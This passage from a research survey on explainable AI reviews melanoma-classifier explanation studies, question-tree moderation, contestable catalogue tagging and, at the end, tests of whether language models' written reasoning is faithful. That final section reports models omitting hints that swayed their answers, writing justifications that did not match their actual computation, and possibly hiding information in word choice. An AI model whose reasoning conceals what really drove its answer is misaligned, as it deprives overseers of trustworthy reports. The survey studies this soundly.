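where L_C is the error in the features and L_A measures how poorly the network's heat map for each feature matches the dermatologists' outlines. Clinicians see the name of a feature, a note on whether the evidence for it is strong, and an outline around the most influential part of the image. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted found that coloured heat maps hid the lesion.

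The feature names are faithful in that the classifier computes its diagnosis from those features. The outlines are less reliable because they still come from a heat map. An outline labelled "grey patterns" shows which area most influenced that feature's score, but not whether the network responded to the greyness. Training also pushed the heat maps to resemble human outlines, so a close resemblance is only weak evidence that the network uses the same visual cues as dermatologists. The heat map was concentrated on the lesion, averaging 35.9 times as strong inside it as outside, compared with 4.1 times for an ordinary network.

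Chanda and colleagues told the annotators the correct diagnosis and asked them to explain it, so that misdiagnoses would not spoil the data. This weakens the annotations, because features chosen to fit a known diagnosis partly record that diagnosis. As with the bird concepts, a network could do well by recognising melanoma first and then reporting features that usually go with it. The count would still produce the diagnosis, but the features would no longer be independent grounds for it.

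The list entry "melanoma simulator", for example, means a mole that resembles a melanoma, so it doesn't identify a particular mark that a reviewer could look for. One annotator chose it for most of the moles, and it became the classifier's most common explanation for mole diagnoses.

Annotators' habits can also affect some patients more than others. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, the set of skin photographs that Furby and colleagues used with their 12 clinicians. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked redness were about one-sixth as high for dark skin as for light skin. A model trained on these annotations reproduced the pattern on new images. If a clinician overlooks redness on dark skin, such a model may also fail to detect it, and its display will seem to confirm the clinician's judgement.

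### Three rounds with 116 clinicians

Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found 26 papers on explaining AI diagnoses of skin cancer, but only eight examined how people interact with the explanations.

Chanda and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one specialist nurse. Each clinician judged 15 photographs, one of them a repeat, as melanoma or mole. In the first round they worked without AI and chose and outlined the features that supported their diagnosis. They judged the same photographs in a second round with the classifier's diagnosis, and in a third with both its diagnosis and its features. At least two weeks passed between rounds, and nobody told the clinicians that the photographs were the same.

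The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a clinician identified correctly. The classifier scored 81% on this measure, and an ordinary network trained on the same images scored 80%.

| Measure | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
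| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone improved accuracy by about six points. The features added 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With the features, 52 clinicians did better than before, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. *Beyond AI advice* reanalyses these data and also finds no benefit from the explanations, although combining the clinicians' and the AI's independent judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

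Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw its features. The increase was larger on the cases the AI got wrong, but that result was not statistically significant, with an interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. The study therefore doesn't establish that the features increased overreliance, but it doesn't rule out a substantial increase either.

Chanda and colleagues report that the features raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the AI by 17.52%. Both increases were highly statistically significant, but the percentages make them look larger than they were. On ten-point scales, average confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, an increase of roughly 3.5% each. The published figures are probably averages of the percentage change on each image, which counts a rise from 2 to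 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%.

Clinicians also seem to have paid little attention to the notes on the strength of the evidence. Their trust averaged 6.95 when the classifier had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it did not. Trust varied far more with whether clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed across both rounds with AI.

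#### How far the explanations matched

The researchers compared the classifier's features with those the clinicians had chosen for themselves in the first round. They measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the total number in the two lists. If a clinician names three features and the classifier names two, with one in common, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

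The average overlap was 0.27 between clinicians and the classifier, and 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. Chanda and colleagues describe this as strong alignment. The classifier matched clinicians about as well as they matched one another, but two clinicians looking at the same lesion usually named rather different features. A dermatologist's disagreement with a displayed feature is therefore not good evidence that the classifier is wrong, because it may reflect a difference within the profession.

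Overlap was higher when the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a mole (0.23). For melanomas, clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more when its features matched their own (correlation 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1). Chanda and colleagues suspect that this was because many clinicians did not accept "melanoma simulator" as an explanation.

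### A small gain in the second study

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison while tracking dermatologists' eye movements. Each of the 76 dermatologists judged 16 photographs, half of them of melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with its diagnosis and features. One group took part online using their own webcams, and the other used a dedicated eye-tracking device on site.

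| Group | Dermatologists | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and features | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| Both | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

Overall, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Each diagnosed 16 photographs, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The gain in the device group was only slightly smaller than in the webcam group. It was not statistically significant, but a group of 25 is too small to detect an effect of this size reliably, so the device group's result is inconclusive.

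Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why this study found a significant gain and the earlier one did not. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, not rate their confidence and trust as well. The classifier had a higher balanced accuracy (86.5% against 81%). It displayed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier display included less certain features, although the 2024 paper describes it as doing so only when there were no confident ones. Any of these changes could have helped, but their effects can't be separated because the researchers made them all at once.

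Another possible reason is that the dermatologists followed the AI more often. Among the cases with usable eye-tracking data, they agreed with it 85.5% of the time without the features and 87.4% with them. The classifier was more accurate than the average dermatologist, so greater agreement alone would tend to raise accuracy. Bansal and colleagues chose their tasks to avoid this ambiguity.

The earlier study found that clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained slightly more from the features. The second study found no such pattern, but it measured experience in years rather than by how often people used the technique, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

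### The same photographs, weeks later

Every dermatologist in the second study saw the features in the later round, with the same photographs in the same order. The two rounds were at least two weeks apart and three weeks on average. The 2.8 points therefore include the effect of anything else that changed between rounds.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have influenced the second, but they cite several studies of visual memory showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. They note that those studies used radiological images, but think the same is probably true of skin lesions. They also did not tell participants that the photographs were repeats.

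This is a reasonable reply to the worry that dermatologists remembered individual lesions, but it doesn't address the effects of practice. By the later round, they knew the task, had used the AI on 16 lesions, and may have formed a view of how far to rely on it. The researchers also accept that participants may have been more diligent in one round than the other.

The 2024 study provides some evidence against a large practice effect. That study also showed the features last, and accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. But the features' real benefit in the 2025 study could easily be smaller than 2.8 points. Showing the features first to half of the dermatologists would have separated their effect from that of practice. Carmichael and colleagues similarly rotated the order in which optometrists saw their displays.

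*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical systems that explain a prediction by comparing it with typical examples, describes a similar design. It lists only one study with clinicians, in which ten people estimated fetal age from ultrasound images alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with the model's explanations.

### Two outputs from one network

The classifier itself also changed between the studies, in a way that affects what its display means. In 2024, the features determined the diagnosis:

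image → features → diagnosis

In 2025, the network had two separate output layers, which the paper calls prediction heads. Both used the same internal representation of the image:

image → shared representation → diagnosis
image → shared representation → features

The diagnosis head does not receive the features, so correcting a wrongly reported feature would leave the diagnosis unchanged.

Chanda and colleagues added a separate diagnosis head because the original classifier could learn only from annotated images and did not perform well enough on new images. The change let the network also learn from images that had a diagnosis but no annotated features. In 2024, they had presented their results as refuting the idea that readable models must be less accurate. Their conclusion held when both kinds of network trained on the same images. But annotations are expensive, and a model that must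 reach its diagnosis through named features can't easily use images without them. The new classifier scored 86.5% on images from the original sources, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from a clinic that had contributed no training images, the two were about equal, at 76.9% and 77.1% respectively.

Training adjusts the shared representation to serve both the diagnosis head and the feature head, so an internal signal for grey patterns may well influence the diagnosis too. But the diagnosis can also depend on something that the feature head does not output, such as an unnamed texture or the colour of the surrounding skin. The display then shows a feature that the network can detect in a lesion it has classified as a melanoma, and a reader will naturally take that feature as the reason for the diagnosis.

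The 2025 results therefore can't show that insight into the classifier's reasoning helped dermatologists do better. They may have done better because the display pointed to something worth checking. A dermatologist who reads "grey patterns" and sees them inside the outline has found real evidence, however the classifier reached its diagnosis. This is a good explanation under Fok and Weld's argument about verification, but it would be a poor one for a hospital trying to find out whether the classifier relies on pen marks.

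#### Testing whether a feature matters

Researchers can test whether a displayed feature affects the diagnosis by changing the feature and checking whether the diagnosis changes. *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends such tests for systems based on typical examples, along with a separate test of whether clinicians make better decisions. For the 2024 classifier, changing the feature scores is enough, because the diagnosis is computed from them. For the 2025 classifier, researchers have to change the feature in the image.

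Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with controls for seven features of skin lesions. They raised one control while keeping the others fixed, and recorded how a classifier's melanoma score changed. To check the method, they trained 16 other classifiers that each detected a single known feature. The method identified the right feature in all 16, compared with 11 for a popular alternative that looks for a direction in the network's activations corresponding to each feature.

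Raising the pigmentation control increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one large set of images. However, that control also made a blue-whitish veil, another sign of melanoma, more apparent in the images, and it changed the veil more than the pigmentation. For three of the seven features, including the veil, the feature's own control was not consistently the one that raised it most. The method is therefore more reliable for showing that a classifier responds to a group of related changes than for identifying which of those changes it responds to.

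### What eye movements can show

Chanda and colleagues used eye tracking because earlier findings about trust and confidence relied on dermatologists' self-reports. They counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. In the webcam study, a fixation lasted between 100 and 300 milliseconds.

| Display | Fixations when the dermatologist agreed with the AI | Fixations when the dermatologist disagreed |
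|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| AI diagnosis and features | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists in both the webcam and the device groups looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI. Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as a sign of mental effort and suggest that disagreement prompts dermatologists to examine a lesion more closely. Alternatively, difficult lesions may lead to both more looking and more disagreement.

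The higher fixation counts with features are just as ambiguous. The screen also had text to read and outlines to inspect, so even someone who learned nothing from them would be expected to make more fixations. Because the counts are totals for each image, they don't distinguish a dermatologist who checked the outlined area against the named feature from one who kept returning to the same dark patch. Chanda and colleagues accept that eye tracking can't reveal why someone looked at a particular spot, and suggest adding questionnaires or asking people to think aloud.

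The measurements also have technical limits. Webcams recorded less than half as many fixations as the dedicated device (8.2 against 19.4 when dermatologists saw only the diagnosis and agreed with it). The fixation results cover 753 of about 1,200 diagnoses, and most of the missing diagnoses are from the webcam group.

Pooling the two groups can also mislead. The researchers rated each lesion's difficulty by how much dermatologists disagreed about it. With the features, the correlation between difficulty and number of fixations was 0.13 in each group separately but 0.01 in the combined data. Without the features, the combined correlation was 0.14, so the pooled results make it look as if the features made hard lesions easier to examine. This apparent effect probably comes from mixing two instruments that count fixations differently.

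More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, with a correlation of −0.44 when the features weren't shown and −0.31 when they were. This fits earlier research in which experts searched images more efficiently, but it doesn't show whether the more experienced dermatologists used the features differently.

### When the explanation is wrong

Researchers could directly test whether dermatologists check the features by attaching false ones to correct diagnoses. If dermatologists accepted a diagnosis just as readily when the outlined area contained none of the claimed grey patterns, the features would be serving as reassurance. The closest recent studies instead examine what happens when a wrong diagnosis comes with an explanation that supports it.

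In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians false AI diagnoses with written, visual or combined explanations. Across all methods, 50% of the physicians trusted the false diagnoses. This is worrying, but the figure on its own doesn't show how many would have trusted the same diagnoses without an explanation.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 623 members of the public to see an AI's diagnosis and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. Each person judged 12 photographs as melanoma or mole, and the AI was right about ten of them.

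The language model generated explanations to fit whatever diagnosis the AI had given. For one mole that the AI misclassified as a melanoma, the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The explanations rarely cited signs that were completely absent, but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Such explanations are close to false feature explanations, although the errors were the AI's own, not planted by the researchers.

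| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis and confidence alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the explanations would give worse results than the diagnosis and confidence alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

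Doctors responded differently. Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the condition in each of 12 photographs covering a much wider range of skin diseases. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the diagnosis and confidence alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanations. DHInsights reports that the difference between these gains was not significant. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resistant to the AI's errors, but this task was a weak test of resistance because the physicians had few correct answers that the AI could lead them to change.

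Specialists start out more accurate than non-specialists, but incorrect AI advice can hurt their accuracy more than correct advice helps it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were right 63% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 7.

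Xu and colleagues found that both the public and the physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. In both melanoma feature studies, dermatologists received the photograph and the AI's diagnosis together.

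## Tags and rule steps attached to moderation and data-catalogue decisions

The second melanoma classifier displayed features that its diagnosis did not depend on. A system that applies a written rule can avoid this by splitting the rule into separate questions and computing the decision from the answers. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) describes such a system for content moderation, eligibility checks and similar work. When the system makes a mistake, a reviewer can look for the wrong answer, correct it and rerun the decision.

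### A policy as a tree of questions

Each question in SemTree has written criteria for the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". Rule experts can write the questions, or a language model can propose them. Another model, the judge, then reads the case and answers. Each answer leads to another question or to a decision, and the system saves the whole path. For the judge, Gao and colleagues mainly use Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability for each option but no written reasons.

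A program arranges the questions using past cases whose correct decision is known. At each branching point it picks the question with the largest information gain:

IG = H(Y) − Σₐ (nₐ/n) H(Yₐ)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct decision among the n cases that reach this point, and H(Yₐ) is the uncertainty among the nₐ cases to which the judge gave answer a. If half of 100 cases break the rule, the uncertainty is one bit. A question that gets a "yes" for exactly those 50 cases removes all of it, and a question that gets a "yes" for all 100 removes none. The order of the questions therefore depends on how the judge answered them in the past and may differ from the order of the conditions in the policy.

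The main example is a Chinese policy on advertisements for products that supposedly make people taller. Clause A, one of six, bans explicit claims of height growth but exempts claims about the development of minors. SemTree's tree for this clause has one question about the claim and one about the exemption. A seller listed a "best-selling height-growth artifact: imported seaweed calcium with magnesium and zinc". The judge correctly found a height claim, but it also answered "yes" to the exemption question, with a probability of 0.51, so the system missed the violation. The listing mentions no child, teenager or age.

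The reviewer opens the exemption question, changes the answer to "no" and copies the phrase in the listing that supports the change. SemTree replays the decision and now reports a violation of clause A. This is much like an intervention on a concept score, except that a changed answer can lead to a question the judge has not yet answered, which the reviewer then has to answer. The correction leaves in place another error, a wrongly reported violation of clause C, for the reviewer to examine next. SemTree saves the correction with the rule version and the reviewer's identity, and developers can use it to train the judge.

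The path shows that the exemption was the failed step and that the judge was almost evenly split, but not why the judge leaned towards "yes". It may have associated calcium supplements with children, or the cause may be something no reader would guess. The copied phrase doesn't help explain the mistake, because it is the reviewer's evidence for the correction.

A reviewer also has to open the listing. SemTree sends a clause to a person when its path ends without a settled answer, but a "yes" at 0.51 counts as settled. In a test on 65 listings, 18 of which violated clause A, a single question about the whole clause caught all 18 and wrongly flagged 24 others. Splitting the clause in two reduced the false alarms to 5 but missed three violations, including the seaweed calcium. Moderators who check only the listings flagged under clause A would not see those three. The seaweed calcium might still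 reach a moderator, but only because it was mistakenly flagged under clause C.

### What a readable path leaves out

Gao and colleagues also tested SemTree on ShARC, a benchmark in which a system reads a rule, a person's question and their circumstances, then answers yes or no, marks the rule as irrelevant, or asks for more information. On 8,276 test cases, the tree was right 67.70% of the time and needed three questions per case on average. Jev was right 68.23% of the time when it chose the final answer directly, so using the readable path lowered accuracy by only 0.53 percentage points.

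One tree serves every rule in this benchmark, so its questions are general. In one case, the rule is that people new to tax credits must order a claim form, and a person who asks whether they need one says only where they live. The judge answers three questions:

- Do the circumstances confirm a required condition? Unknown (0.94).
- Is the person's question about the rule's topic? Yes (0.90).
- Do the circumstances show that the condition is not met? Unknown (0.79).

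The system then asks for more information. The path is easy to follow, but its last question has no effect, because all three possible answers at that point lead to the same decision. Gao and colleagues found two such questions, which together came up in 1,786 test cases. A reviewer could notice them by studying the whole tree, but not by reading a single path.

An answer can also affect the decision in a way its wording doesn't suggest. All 502 test cases with an irrelevant rule received "unknown" at the top of the tree, and the question about relevance appears only on that branch. If a reviewer changed such an "unknown" to "no", the replay would skip the relevance question, so a defensible correction could make the decision worse, as it can with leaky concept scores.

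The meaning of an answer also depends on the model acting as judge. A tree built for a different judge was right only 47.87% of the time when Jev answered its questions. On one question, the other judge answered "yes" to 199 of 5,243 cases and "unknown" to none, while Jev answered "yes" to 2,156 and "unknown" to 1,244. Both models were given the same wording and cases, so a reviewer can't tell from the wording alone what a model's "yes" means. Building a new tree from Jev's own answers fixed most of the problem.

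On BANKING77, which sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 types, repairs to individual steps raised accuracy from 82.04% to 86.16%. About two-thirds of that gain came from automatically choosing a better threshold for turning the judge's scores into answers. The rest came after Gao and colleagues retrained the judge on 83 errors, confirmed in a review of 122 disputed answers, and reworded 14 questions. They also trained a language model to edit the trees. On 349 ShARC development cases, its edits raised accuracy from 64.47% to 73.35% in one run and to 70.20% in another.

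These all measure the system's accuracy. Gao and colleagues report no experiment with moderators or caseworkers, so it is unknown how often reviewers would find the faulty answer or how long they would take.

### Arguments and sources for a catalogue tag

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, point out that a probability alone gives a reviewer no specific reasoning to challenge. Their proposal concerns data catalogues, which record what a company's sensors and data fields mean. Errors in a catalogue can spread. For example, if someone labels a mixed-air sensor as a discharge-air sensor, monitoring software may mistake normal mixing for a broken heating coil and send out a technician.

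In one data-catalogue design, AI agents propose tags and argue for and against each one, giving each argument a source and a base score from 0 to 1. A data steward, the employee responsible for the catalogue, can accept, reject, change or add arguments before the system stores the tag. The system uses a fixed formula to choose the winning tag, so an auditor can recompute the result later without running a model.

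Akhtar and Freeman illustrate this with an invented warranty claim for an air-handling unit. The unit reported a temperature fault, and a technician replaced its temperature sensor. The agents have to decide whether the cause was a drifting sensor or a loose linkage on a damper, the flap that controls airflow.

| Proposed tag | Argument | Source | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | For: the fault code concerns temperature | Warranty claim | 0.70 |
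| Sensor drift | For: the technician replaced the sensor | Warranty claim | 0.65 |
| Sensor drift | For: a bulletin's title mentions sensor drift | Service bulletin | 0.80 |
| Sensor drift | Against: the damper did not move on command | Sensor data | 0.75 |
| Sensor drift | Against: the bulletin covers other serial numbers | Bulletin and claim | 0.75 |
| Damper linkage | For: the damper did not move on command | Sensor data | 0.80 |
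| Damper linkage | For: the technician saw a loose linkage | Technician's note | 0.85 |
| Damper linkage | Against: the fault code points to a sensor | Warranty claim | 0.70 |

For each tag, arguments on the same side strengthen one another and arguments on opposite sides weaken one another. The formula updates every argument's strength ten times:

new strength = σ(base score + 0.3 × supporters' strengths − 0.3 × opponents' strengths)

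Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the first round, the fault code's strength as an argument for sensor drift is

σ(0.70 + 0.3(0.65 + 0.80) − 0.3(0.75 + 0.75)) = σ(0.685) = 0.665

After ten rounds it is 0.683. A tag's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it. Sensor drift starts ahead, with a margin of 0.907 against 0.839 for the damper linkage.

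The steward then rejects the argument from the bulletin's title, because the bulletin doesn't cover this unit's serial number, and adds an argument from the note in which the technician recorded that the new sensor did not clear the fault. The margin for sensor drift falls to −1.016, and the damper linkage wins. The record keeps the rejected argument, the reason for rejecting it, the steward's identity and the version of each source. An engineer who doubts the tag months later can see which document misled the agents and who corrected the error.

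The scores are much less informative than the sources. Akhtar and Freeman chose the scores in this example themselves. In their working software, the agent that writes an argument also scores it, and the scores can vary between runs. They also warn that the margins depend on how the agents divide the evidence. The fault code and the replaced sensor come from the same claim. If the two had counted as one argument with a base score of 0.70, the formula would have given sensor drift a margin of about zero, and the damper linkage would have won before any review.

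The display can also mislead. In the working software's one full example, a sensor called AHU-1-DISCH-T, the two leading tags had margins of 0.045 and 0.044. The software rescaled these to 1.00 and 0.99, which a steward could easily mistake for near-certainty about both tags.

Akhtar and Freeman want to prevent stewards from approving proposals without reading them. A rejection with a reason is good evidence that someone read the argument, but an acceptance only marks the argument as reviewed, which is little better evidence than a click on an ordinary approval button. Parts of the design, including a history that nobody can overwrite, are still only proposed, and they say that the design's effects on review workload and decision quality "have not been measured".

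### Tags in moderators' hands

Studies of simpler displays give some idea of what to expect. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of them that involved professional moderators.

In one experiment, 25 moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts for hate speech. They saw 800 posts with no added information, 800 with the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on particular phrases. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

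The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. The policy text saved no time, so the benefit probably came from linking the rule to particular words. Accuracy did not change significantly with either display, even on posts with wrong tags. 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. The tags came from human annotators because the best published model was too unreliable, and they included some deliberate errors. The results therefore apply to fairly accurate tags used by people who already know the policy well.

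Less experienced people may react differently. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowdworkers to judge 30 posts. Those who saw only the name of the group a post targeted took about four seconds longer per post than people without help and were no more accurate. Sentences explaining the implied stereotype raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points when experts wrote them and by 2.4 when a language model did. The model's explanation wrongly described one such post as harmless, and 39.8% of the people who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none.

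In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a model to select tags that add information to an existing judgement. In their study, 232 crowdworkers saw conversations with a chatbot, along with one group of annotators' verdict on whether the last reply was toxic. The selected tags, such as "promotes violence", came with an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

| Additional help | Correct |
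|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| AI's label only | 48.2% |
| Tags from another method | 48.0% |
| New tags with excerpt and explanation | 60.9% |

This is a large gain over a label-only baseline, though the study can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the excerpts and explanations. The low scores are also puzzling, because the annotators' verdict was right 84.7% of the time in the researchers' test data. Unless the conversations in the experiment were unusually hard, people would have done much better by copying the verdict on their screens.

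### Reasons for more than one answer

People who see only a suggested answer can be much less accurate when it is wrong. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers difficult questions about food assistance. Those without help answered 49% correctly, and those with a chatbot that was 96–100% accurate answered 76.3% correctly. But on easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds.

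*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested a format close to the one Akhtar and Freeman propose. Members of the public reported illegal posts and had to choose the law each post broke. An AI gave 150 people a single suggestion with a short rationale. It gave another 150 people arguments for and against several laws.

| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
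|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong was too large to be due to chance, though the difference when it was right could have been. If these rates held at other levels of AI accuracy, the arguments would give better results overall whenever the AI was right less than about 86% of the time. The arguments also took longer to use: when the AI was right, the median time per decision was 236 seconds, against 204. They did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports, which is discouraging for a catalogue meant to preserve a steward's reasoning.

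Another option is to show the sources without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this in fact-checking. On claims the AI had judged correctly, people who saw only the evidence it had found, alongside search results, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without its help. On claims the AI had got wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, so the evidence did not mislead them. Displays that led people to rely on the AI too much helped when it was right but hurt when it was wrong. The comparison covers only claims on which the AI was unsure, which are also the cases Akhtar and Freeman would send for full argument. A catalogue could therefore show stewards the relevant page of the manual before the proposed tag.

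## Whether readers can tell which reasoning steps mattered

SemTree computes its decision from its answers to written questions, so a reviewer can change an answer and see whether the decision changes. When a language model reasons in free text, no fixed rule connects its sentences to its answer. This text may run to hundreds of sentences of planning, arithmetic and reconsideration, and it reads much like a person working through a problem. Researchers have experimented on models to find out how far the text reflects what produced the answer, but far fewer have tested whether people can tell from the text which steps mattered.

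### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network processes the question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model writes its reasoning this way, and then its final answer.

A language model's written reasoning is both output for people to read and input for the rest of the model's work. Once a model has written "20 − 4 = 16", it can use the 16 later instead of calculating it again. But each run of the network also involves a lot of calculation that never appears as text, and the network still has the original question as input when it writes the answer. The answer therefore doesn't have to depend on the written steps, whereas a concept bottleneck model has to compute its decision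 from its concept scores.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer as soon as it has read the question, then write a justification for it. It may need the extra runs of the network that writing provides, even though the words don't describe the calculation. Or it may carry information in its choice or order of words, where a reader wouldn't notice it.

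*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes that a text is faithful only if its steps influence the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, and the text discloses every critical cause. A text can meet only part of this standard. For example, every line of arithmetic may have contributed to an answer while the text omits that the model also followed a suggestion in the question.

### Planting a hint

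Researchers can check whether a model's written reasoning omits a cause only if they know something that influenced the answer, so they supply an influence themselves. They ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with one, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention the hint.

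*CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and each hint suggests a wrong answer. The score is

switched answers whose text acknowledges the hint's influence ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly without a hint, switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them when given one, and acknowledges the hint in its reasoning for 8 of those 40. Its score is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

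*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts an early test from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models did not mention a biasing feature of the prompt when justifying answers it had influenced. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that newer models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) reports a figure that looks much better. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 398 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. The model chose that option 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the hint. In a smaller set of cases that the researchers selected for closer study,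 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the professor.

The 73% isn't comparable with the earlier 20%. In about two-thirds of the selected cases, the professor's opinion had not changed the answer, and a model can easily mention advice it then rejects. Li and colleagues also point out that a text can mention a hint without describing how it affected the answer.

A low score indicates that the text is incomplete because it omits the hint, but what it does contain may still be accurate. The test also covers only the influences that researchers think to plant, whereas a reviewer usually wants to know about influences that nobody planted.

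### Changing the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced two such tests, one that stops a model partway through its reasoning and has it answer at once, and one that removes steps. If the answer stays the same without most of the reasoning, it probably didn't depend on the missing part.

Another version of the test puts a mistake in the last step. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored its reasoning. But *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that the model may instead have relied on earlier steps or on a memorised answer.

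Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) suggests that a weak model relies more on what it has just written because it does part of its reasoning by writing. The paper also describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model wrote plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given, but the trace showed that a different calculation had produced its output.

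More recent results show that written steps can matter a great deal. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports tests on problems that require several linked steps. The researchers either edited the words of a step or kept the words and overwrote the network's activations at that point in the text. They counted a success only when the model then gave the specific new answer implied by the changed step.

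For the model Qwen3-4B, editing the words succeeded in 88.2% of 873 cases, and overwriting the activations succeeded in 78.3% of 851. Overwriting activations at random positions succeeded in no more than 12.5%. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its steps, and overwriting its activations succeeded in 54.8% of cases. For the larger model, the gap between the two methods was widest on two-step problems, at 20.2 percentage points, and narrowest on six-step problems, at 6.6, so the simpler test, editing the words, overstated the model's reliance on its reasoning most where it performed best.

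Some tests change the written steps to see whether the answer changes, and others check whether the text mentions a hint that influenced the answer. A text passes the first kind and fails the second if the model follows every step it writes but never mentions the hint that set its direction. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines the tests by inserting a hint into the reasoning itself and checking whether the output changes.

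Neither test is designed to find information hidden in the choice of words. To look for it, researchers reword the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning and check whether the model does worse. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results from all three kinds of test, and found that no leading developer does so.

### Eighty readers and fifty questions

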